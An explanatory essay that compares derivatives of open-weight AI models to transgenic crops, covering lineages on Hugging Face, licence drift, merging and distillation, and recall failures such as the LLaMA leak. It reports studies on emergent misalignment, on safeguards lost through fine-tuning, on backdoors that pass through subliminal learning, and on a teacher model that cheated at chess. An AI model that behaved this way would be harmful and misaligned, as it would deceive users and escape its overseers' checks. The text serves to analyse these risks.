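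Fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new examples. For each batch of examples, software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's error, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Thousands of these shifts add up to a total change $\Delta W$, so a table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \Delta W.$$

Whoever fine-tunes a model pays only for the change in weights, $\Delta W$. The original developer has already paid for the base weights, $W$, which contain most of what the model can do. A hobbyist can therefore produce a capable model that they could not have trained from scratch.

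Full fine-tuning needs memory for every weight and for a running record of how each one is changing, which puts the largest models beyond most people's machines. An adapter avoids most of that cost. The most common kind leaves $W$ alone and restricts the change to the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number that the user chooses. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights, and $r$ = 8. Then $B$ and $A$ have 32,768 weights each, and their total of 65,536 is about 0.4% of the number in $W$. The adapter can change $W$ in only eight independent directions instead of 4,096, but that is enough for many purposes. An adapter file works only with its parent. Anyone who has both can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, which gives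 an ordinary stand-alone model.

Merging averages the weights of finished models, usually unequally:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2.$$

Averaging the weights of two models takes no data or training, only arithmetic on their files. If both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same $W$, the result is $W + \alpha\,\Delta W_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_2$. It keeps $W$ in full and each parent's changes, $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, at reduced strength, whereas transgenes don't blend in this way.

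Merging works mainly between models that share an ancestor. The tables must have the same shape, and the units inside the two networks must also play the same roles in the same order. A tiny network shows why. It has two internal units and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x),$$

which always equals $x$. Its weights going into the units are (1, −1) and its weights coming out are also (1, −1). Swapping the two units turns both pairs into (−1, 1) and leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the original network with the swapped one makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero whatever the input. Two models trained separately from random starting points almost never have their units in matching order, while two fine-tuned versions of one parent usually keep the parent's order.

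This limit resembles the one on bentgrass, which could cross only with close relatives. It constrains models less, because copying, quantizing and fine-tuning don't require a second model. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can work across different architectures, but it copies no weights and so doesn't produce a derivative in the sense used here.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

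People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with its parent model and the method they used to make it. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg downloaded the records of all 1.86 million models then public on the site and used these tags to link derivatives to their parents. The resulting family trees connect each base model to everything derived from it.

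One of Laufer and colleagues' examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree spans five generations and includes the base model and 146 derivatives, many of them from outside IBM. The base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Laufer and colleagues found the same tendency across the site, where quantized models and adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants. So a large share of any family consists of models without descendants, which people made to use rather than to build on.

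Some lineages have reached nearly 40 generations in the few years that model-sharing sites have existed. But many families are broad and shallow, because most people start from a popular base model rather than from someone else's derivative. In a broad family, a flaw in the base model can pass directly to nearly every member, while a flaw introduced partway down a branch can reach only the models below it.

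The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, probably because of competition from newer base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked which developers' models people chose as parents each month. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% to 69%. A new parent can therefore become dominant within about two years, whereas engineered maize took well over a decade to reach 90% of American fields. The comparison is loose, since Qwen is a family of several hundred models and the 69% describes new derivatives rather than all those in use.

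Merges were much rarer than the other methods in the 2025 data. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if they become common, nearly all the separate trees could join into one network. Random network theory supports the idea that this would happen suddenly. If merges link $F$ trees at random, one dominant cluster starts to form when the number of merges passes about $F/2$. But people don't pick merge partners at random. The merges most likely to work are between descendants of the same base model, and these create a loop inside one tree instead of joining two. A single network therefore seems less likely than under the random model, unless many trees that look separate in the records already share an undeclared ancestor.

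### Fast changes in one direction

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. They compared the tags on each model's page, which list its licence, languages, task and so on, rather than the weights. They counted the words in the tags and gave rare words more influence. Members of the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

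Random mutation would give the opposite result. Suppose a position in space represents each model's description, and each child moves away from its parent by an independent random amount with average squared length $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance from parent to child is then $\sigma^2$. Between siblings it is $2\sigma^2$, because both have moved. Now add a shift $\delta$ that all the children share:

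$$\text{parent to child: } |\delta|^2+\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{sibling to sibling: } 2\sigma^2.$$

The shared shift $\delta$ cancels between siblings, so they are closer to each other than to their parent whenever $|\delta|^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. On this reading, people who modify a model mostly change it in the same direction, and the shared change outweighs the individual differences. The listed task changed in 23% of parent-child pairs, and lists of supported languages shrank, usually towards English alone.

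Some of the shared shift may come from record-keeping. Siblings' pages have a tag naming their common parent, which the parent's own page doesn't need, and fine-tuning tools fill in parts of the page automatically. Laufer and colleagues found similar patterns in the longer written descriptions known as model cards, but about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase marking them as automatically generated. The result is good evidence of directed change in what people write about models, but weaker evidence of such change in the models themselves.

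Licences are a useful case because the tag itself matters, as it is where the next user finds the terms. Of 320,065 recorded inheritances, 14.98%, or about 48,000, had a different licence on the child than on the parent. To find the direction of these changes, Laufer and colleagues searched for the ranking of the 20 most common licences that best fitted them. If changes were equally common in both directions, the best ranking would fit only about half of them. The one they found fits 84%. The first eight places are five licences that Google or Meta wrote for their own models and three others that restrict use, while the last eight include no company's own licence.

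Google's licence for its Gemma models comes first in the ranking. It forbids some uses, such as making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. People most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences with no such conditions. Changing the label probably doesn't release anybody from Google's terms, but the next user sees only the label. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement, though much the same pattern could appear if people were carelessly entering the licence they know best.

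Conditions that exist only in a licence tend to weaken as a model family grows, and so does the documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, so the original developer's warnings may not reach people who use grandchild models. By contrast, a laboratory can find a transgene in any plant that inherits it.

Licence drift may matter less in future because many large models now start with permissive terms. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion weights released this year, 59% carry the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of a Hugging Face report from 14 August 2026 by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Both licences give general permission to modify, redistribute and sell the models.

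### How many descendants there are

The August report put the number of public models at 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, or about 2,500 new models a day. In a passage that Constellation Research quotes, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with another 180 to 210 appearing daily. Google's models followed with 82,506. At its August rate, Qwen would have had about 175,000 derivatives by the end of November, and 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face's next survey found more than 170,000.

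Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 15 August 2026) reported that the company claimed more than 300,000 derivatives without saying how it had counted them. Two differences in method could account for much of the gap.

Published figures for Qwen differ partly because they define derivatives differently. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026) relays two counts from Hugging Face's spring report: more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 when all models with Qwen tags are included. If that ratio still held in August, the wider count would have been about 270,000. The figures also differ in which sites they cover. Alibaba claimed over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while the August report lists 2.045 billion on Hugging Face, so the company must be including downloads from elsewhere. Alibaba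 runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and also distributes Qwen through its cloud service.

A stricter definition would give a lower number than either. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its parent is one of about 1,500 major language models and it has more than five lifetime downloads. They leave out copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the most popular format for home use. Qwen's own team made only 54 of them. If the total of 151,448 includes all the conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it. Whether to count them depends on the purpose. They add no new abilities, so a study of innovation can ignore them, but each one is another working copy that the developer doesn't control.

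By August, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while about 44,000 models, 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion weights accounted for 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion accounted for 1%.

These figures exaggerate the concentration, because they count any request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times a day, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count. The low counts for most other models are harder to dismiss as a counting error, since bots only raise counts. They suggest that far fewer derivatives have any effect than exist. Even so, a model with a single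 download can do damage if the person who downloaded it intends harm.

The records also leave out an unknown number of models. A company that fine-tunes a model for internal use has no reason to upload the result, and cloud services keep their own copies. If an uploader leaves out the parent tag, the model looks like the start of a new family, and investigators must examine the weights to find its ancestor. Even correct tags can mislead. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, is a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to fine-tune. A model built on Unsloth's copy of Qwen descends from Qwen, but a count of only immediate parents would attribute it to Unsloth.

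### Copying by choice

Pollen spreads whether or not anyone wants it to. After Scotts removed its bentgrass fields in Oregon, the escaped plants kept flowering and setting seed, and the only people who had to pay for anything were those trying to kill them. Nearly every copy of a model, by contrast, exists because a person or company wanted it and set aside storage for it, and anyone who runs it has to pay for hardware and electricity. If everyone lost interest in a model, its files would remain on disks all over the world, rather like buried seed, but no new copies would appear.

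People help plants spread too, sometimes by accident, as grain handlers did with StarLink maize. But plants can also spread without people, whereas model weights on a disk can't. A model that copied itself to other machines would be a serious exception.

Demand therefore limits how many copies people make, but it doesn't give anyone control over the total. Each person decides only about their own copy, and a model survives as long as one person keeps it. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% to 11% because people started using other models, but nobody removed the earlier derivatives.

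Demand also acts on models much as natural selection acts on plants. A model becomes more common if people find it worth copying, which depends on how well it works, whether it runs on their hardware, what the licence allows and whether their existing tools support it. The need to run on cheap hardware is a strong influence. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of models on Hugging Face grew by 21.5%, while the number in GGUF format grew by 464%. By then, volunteers had produced GGUF versions of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about 2.8 trillion weights. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that period, many of them adapted to show off their hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models above 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones.

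This kind of selection removes some flaws much faster than natural selection could. A harmful gene in a wild population declines over generations, but users can drop a bad model on the day that a better one appears. What counts is whether the flaw bothers the person making the copy. Suppose a copy is worth $v$ to that person and costs them $c$, and using it does harm $h$ to other people. The person will make the copy if

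$$v > c,$$

while people as a whole gain from it only if

$$v > c + h.$$

The first condition doesn't include harm to others. A model that gives its users wrong answers will lose them, but a flaw that nobody notices has no effect on $v$, so it spreads as far as the model's other qualities carry it, as a neutral gene does when it sits next to a useful one. A model that is good at writing scams is worth more to a scammer because of what it does to other people. Bentgrass had a similar advantage in the Oregon ditches, where glyphosate resistance helped the plant and made it a nuisance to everybody else.

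The decision to copy is also becoming less direct. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Programmers put its name in their software, which fetches it whenever it runs, so nobody chooses each download individually. Constellation Research quotes the August report as saying that Qwen has become "part of the default workflow" for developers, which suggests that many people now use it without comparing it with alternatives.

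A person using a software agent may specify only the task and let the agent choose the model. Hugging Face reports that coding agents search its site for models, build and upload datasets, and run training jobs, which are most of the steps needed to make a derivative. The agents had made tens of millions of requests by early July 2026, and their traffic was growing. Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of agent traffic but not the agents' share of all traffic. That share is probably still small, because one sentence-conversion model alone had well over a billion downloads in a similar period. However, the agent figures cover only requests made through one software library.

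Agents only began identifying themselves during April, and Hugging Face advises against comparisons with that month. 华尔街见闻 makes such a comparison when it reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 67.8% of agent traffic in April to 44.4% in July. From May to July, Claude Code's share rose from 6.4% to 44.4%, while that of OpenAI's Codex rose from 14.1% to 20.8%. Much of this change may come from better identification, because unidentified tools made up almost 60% of agent traffic in May and still nearly a quarter in July.

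## Which traits pass from one model to another

Creeping bentgrass became a problem in Oregon because of one trait, resistance to the weedkiller that crews relied on near water. With models too, the number of copies matters less than what they inherit. Publishing a model releases its knowledge, its skills and its training to refuse harmful requests. The weights may also contain backdoors, hidden rules that change the model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and they contain weaknesses to adversarial inputs, text designed to make the model misbehave.

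Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and to decline some of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safeguards are much less durable. Enough fine-tuning can undo them in any model, and people have shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable them. In practice, knowledge often persists when refusals are lost, but experiments suggest that this depends less on the kind of trait than on where in the weights it is stored.

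### Knowledge and refusals

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged post-trained models with their pretrained ancestors by averaging the weights in various proportions. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, an equal mix scored 44.0% on a hard exam covering many subjects. The pretrained version scored 42.4% and the post-trained one 39.8%, so the mix had lost no knowledge. On a test of following explicit instructions, an ability developed in post-training, the mix scored 46.4%, about halfway between the pretrained model's 19.4% and the post-trained model's 77.1%.

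Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests. As the pretrained version's share grew, toxicity rose, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed level. Neither test measures refusals directly, but the pattern fits the usual view that a model can become less restrained without losing knowledge.

Averaging explains most of this. As in any merge of related models, the pretrained weights that both versions share stay at full strength, and only the change from post-training shrinks. Knowledge survives because both versions have it. Useful skills that come from post-training weaken, as refusals do. On difficult mathematics problems, the post-trained Gemma scored 55.8%, the equal mix 43.3% and the pretrained version 16.3%.

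A merged model can even keep refusing harmful prompts after it loses the ability to judge how harmful they are. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model. One learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, with 77.0% accuracy. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful prompts and refused 88.0% of them. The researchers then merged the two equally, using four standard methods. The merged models still refused between 81% and 85% of the disguised prompts, but their accuracy at judging harm fell to 12.9% or less, worse than guessing. They also refused more harmless requests than the original Gemma did.

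Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the weight changes. Refusal training changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as training on the harm-sorting task did, partly because it used about 29 times as many examples. When they retrained the refusal model on as few examples as the harm-sorting model, refusals survived less well, at 29% to 69% depending on the method. But harm-sorting barely recovered, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the result. The study covers only one small model and one pair of tasks, but it shows that refusals aren't always lost first.

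Fine-tuning threatens refusals more than merging does. *SafeMERGE* reports that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. A plausible reason is that a set of mathematics problems, for example, contains no harmful requests, so nothing in the training corrects the weights if refusals start to weaken. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues describe the same loss in models specialised for technical fields. They also report that adding back part of the weight change from safety training makes these models safer without making them less useful.

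Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can do worse than weaken its refusals. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began to express hostile aims on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect grows with model size and appears consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the problem.

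Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely. Further training can easily remove both good and bad behaviour that a model acquired late in training. Which kind a model's derivatives lose depends largely on what people train them for, and many people want a model that refuses less.

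Quantization doesn't train for anything, so it should pass on most traits, though it might seem likely to erase small changes. In Choudhary and colleagues' refusal model, only 0.1% of the weights had moved by more than 0.002, while rounding might use steps of 0.01. But small changes don't simply vanish. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a weight by $\delta$, which is smaller than the rounding step $s$. If the weight could be anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the shift pushes it across one with probability $\delta/s$, and the rounded weight then moves by a full step. The average change is

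$$\frac{\delta}{s}\times s = \delta.$$

If fine-tuning changes each weight by $\delta$ = 0.001 and the quantization step is $s$ = 0.01, one weight in ten moves by ten times the intended amount, and the rest don't move. Over millions of weights, the fine-tuned change survives on average, with added noise. A behaviour that depends on a delicate balance among a few weights could still fail, so a quantized model's refusals still need to be tested.

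Weaknesses to adversarial inputs tend to be passed on with the pretrained weights. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged models inherit such weaknesses from a shared pretrained ancestor, even though the merged models in its tests still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. Both results are consistent with averaging the parents' weights, since the parents shared the weaknesses and the refusal training. Testing a merged model only with plainly worded requests can therefore make it look safer than it is.

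### Merging with a misaligned parent

A 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary. Later work shows that the outcome depends on the proportions in which the models are merged, what the other parent model contains and which harm is measured.

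In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used adapters that other researchers had trained on bad advice, one on harmful medical answers and another on risky financial ones. Both had made their models broadly misaligned on unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one and, separately, with a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task. They matched the sizes of the weight changes so that a given share meant the same dilution in each case.

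The table shows how much broad misalignment remained in the medical model as the second adapter's share rose. A value of 100% is the weighted average of the two parents' rates if the second adapter was misaligned, or the undiluted medical model's rate if it was benign.

| Model and partner | 10% partner | 25% partner | 40% partner | 50% partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
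| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Merging a misaligned model equally with a benign one halves the harmful weight change but removes about 99% of the broad misalignment. The misalignment can persist if the misaligned model makes up most of the merge. Merging two misaligned models preserves almost all of the misalignment, even though the two learned it from different subjects.

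The narrow harm lasts longer than the broad misalignment. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the Qwen mix, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, but the model still gave 37% as much bad medical advice as before. Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone who merges a suspicious adapter into a model and then asks it general questions may find nothing wrong, even though the model would still mislead a patient. Their experiments cover only adapters, so merging whole models might give different figures.

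Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging can create an ability that both parents largely lack. They used adapters that let one model read another's internal activity and answer questions about it. Two adapters had each learned a single task, and a third had learned both. The third identified, in 23.7% of cases, a secret word that the other model was concealing, although nobody had trained it to do so. The single-task adapters reached at most 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%.

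Averaging two weight changes, in any proportions, can produce only combinations of those two changes. Between 63% and 70% of the jointly trained adapter's change (measured by its squared size) was in directions that no such combination could reach. People who merge models can therefore spread and combine existing abilities, but an ability that arises only from learning two things together needs further training.

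### How image ability spreads

Handling images is a good test of whether fine-tuning can add a new ability to a family of models, because an ordinary text model has no component for processing images. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, looked for such gains in the Hugging Face records that Laufer and colleagues had collected. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models, 50 (0.218%) produced a model tagged for image-and-text tasks. So did 12 of 11,594 merges and 14 of 10,487 quantizations.

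The true rates are probably even lower. Quantization only rounds weights, so it can't enable a text model to process images, and the 14 cases almost certainly reflect wrong or inconsistent tags. If mislabelling is equally common among fine-tuned models, it would account for about 30 of the 50 apparent gains.

Models fine-tuned from a parent that handles images usually keep that ability. Of the 1,063 recorded cases in which fine-tuning produced an image model, 1,005 (94.5%) started from a parent that already handled images. Of the models fine-tuned from image models, 65.9% kept an image-and-text tag. Some of the rest may also have kept the ability, since a tag records the uploader's intended use.

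In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their genes become common in it. Cebrian found a similar concentration among image models. One parent, Donut, accounted for 28.2% of the recorded fine-tuning from one image model to another, and the top three parents together accounted for 48.9%. The number of important founders grew over time. Major families differed greatly in how soon they gained image ability. Gemma's first image model came about a month after its first text model. For GLM, a Chinese family, the gap was about 26 months.

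About 60% of image models had no recorded parent. Many are less independent than this suggests, because developers often build an image model by joining an image-processing component to an existing text model. The new model inherits much of the text model's knowledge, but the records show no parent if the developer doesn't name the text model as one. Image ability itself still enters a family mainly through deliberate engineering, and later models then inherit it.

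### Traits that pass through a teacher's outputs

Distillation trains a student model on another model's answers and doesn't copy its weights, so people can distil from a model whose weights are private. They normally want the student to learn what the answers show. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits that seem unrelated to the answers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

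*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues ran the experiment with a preference for owls, among other traits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recounts that the preference did not pass on when the teacher and student came from different base models.

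Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result less mysterious. In simplified form, let teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta$, and let a small change $\Delta$ give the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the table $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the outputs, its first small step changes its weights by

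$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top}J\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards that change whenever the two models' outputs differ. This is true whatever the prompts are about. If $\Delta$ was a small training step towards loving cats, the student's step also goes partly in that direction.

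The proof requires both models to start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ for many reasons besides $\Delta$, and the student's weights affect its outputs differently from the teacher's, so the overlap could be positive, negative or zero. Transfer is then still possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large the effect will be after thousands of steps.

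More worrying traits than a liking for cats can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues planted a backdoor in a teacher, a version of Qwen with 9 billion weights, that made it answer in French to 95.5% of prompts containing a woman's name. They then trained three students from the same base model on about 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. The rule also worked for women's names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

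The students in this experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), which contain much more information than the token it picked. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers the teacher wrote, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the share of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. A company that serves a private model can withhold its probabilities, but anyone who has a model's weights can compute all of them, so publishing weights makes the stronger form of transfer available to everyone.

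In another of their experiments, the teacher model cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning, quantization or merging. Since the backdoor is part of a fine-tuned change, quantization should mostly preserve it, and merging with a clean relative should weaken it. The effect of further fine-tuning is harder to predict. Ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so they neither reinforce the backdoor nor correct it, and the people doing the training have no sign that it is there.

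Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. It did so in 0.9% of answers with Qwen's usual instruction and 13.0% with none, not far above the 8.9% before training. The preference had in effect become an accidental backdoor, which a tester using a different opening instruction would miss.

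Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter too, and that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that it was a by-product of adapters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect without adapters in a model with 160 million weights, so it doesn't require them, though they may be important in larger models.

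### Transfer between unrelated families

Several experiments support the original finding that hidden traits pass only between models that share a base. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated open models, and failed in both directions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family stayed below 10%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter-counting.

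*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a model's love of cats shifts its choice of numbers in a way that depends on arbitrary details of its internal structure. A student model can learn the preference from those numbers only if its own structure links them to the preference in the same way, which is unlikely unless both models started from nearly the same weights.

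Other experiments show that hidden traits sometimes pass between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues compared students whose teachers had a particular preference with control students whose teachers had none. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the typical gain among those was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different architectures, only 14% of students beat every control, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen and Llama students learned from the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

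The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since an effect this weak is easy to miss in a small experiment. The form of the data matters too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other studies in which traits passed between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. With this training, sharing a base model did not consistently help the preference pass on in their smaller models. Most of their models were tiny by current standards, but relying on a different base model to block hidden traits is still risky.

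*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as GPT, removed every mention of that name from its outputs, and trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of them. The student then ranked GPT as its most likely identity. When the researchers tried four other identities, each of those also ranked first in its own test. No GPT model took part in the experiment, so a model that calls itself GPT was not necessarily trained on a GPT model's outputs. This makes it harder to identify which models were trained on a closed company's outputs.

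### Descent, blending and introgression

Fine-tuning and quantization pass on traits by ordinary descent. The new model starts with all its parent's weights and keeps most of the parent's traits unless its developer trains them away. Image ability spreads within model families this way, as do the weaknesses of a popular base model.

Merging is more like crossing, but it weakens a trait that only one of the models has, whereas crossing can pass on a transgene intact. Suppose a fine-tuned model merges equally with a relative that lacks its trait, the result merges with another such relative, and so on. After $n$ rounds, the weight change behind the trait has $1/2^n$ of its original strength, which is below 2% after six rounds. The trait fades as the rest of a crop's genome does during backcrossing. Traits that all the partners share don't fade this way. Relatives usually have the same base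 model, so merging them repeatedly won't dilute a flaw in that base.

Distillation between model families most closely resembles introgression. A trait from the teacher enters the weights of a student with a different ancestor, and models derived from that student can then inherit it. One round of training is enough, whereas introgression requires repeated crossing. Distillation also leaves less evidence than a transgene does, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights.

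Introgression also requires the trait to last, which is doubtful for a preference that disappears when the opening instruction changes. Skills that people teach openly through distillation are more likely to last, since users want them and later developers have a reason to keep them. The bentgrass gene has crossed only into close relatives, but distillation can pass a skill between unrelated models if the teacher's answers plainly demonstrate it and the student can learn it. Hidden traits have so far passed between model families more weakly and less reliably.

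## Whether a released model can be recalled

A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model can delete its own files in minutes, but copies of the weights may survive elsewhere, people may keep using them, and the effects of that use may continue after it stops. Whether the deletion counts as a recall depends on which of these must be reversed.

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open language model on posts from a message board known for hate speech. He had it post there more than 30,000 times before shutting it off, and he put the weights on Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, the site's chief executive first offered to keep the model up with more warnings and fewer one-click tools, but the staff eventually blocked access. These steps ended Kilcher's own use of the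 model and Hugging Face's supply of new copies, but they did not affect the copies that other people already had or the posts that people had already read.

### Copies

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the complete set appeared on the website 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central host that could delete it. Users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

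Meta responded with takedown requests. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta's agent asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl and alleged that most of other users' copies of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but it had no control over sharing through BitTorrent. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes the two US senators, who wrote in June that the full model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world".

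Even a recall within hours of release can fail. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face account at the end of August 2024, about two years after the model became public. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researchers had identified the model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. One of them was calling for the withdrawal of models that could produce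 images of child abuse.

By 7 September, little more than a week later, a community account had a copy online. Its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, later showed 2.36 million downloads. A second copy is in Comfy-Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, which describes its file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the code, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact.

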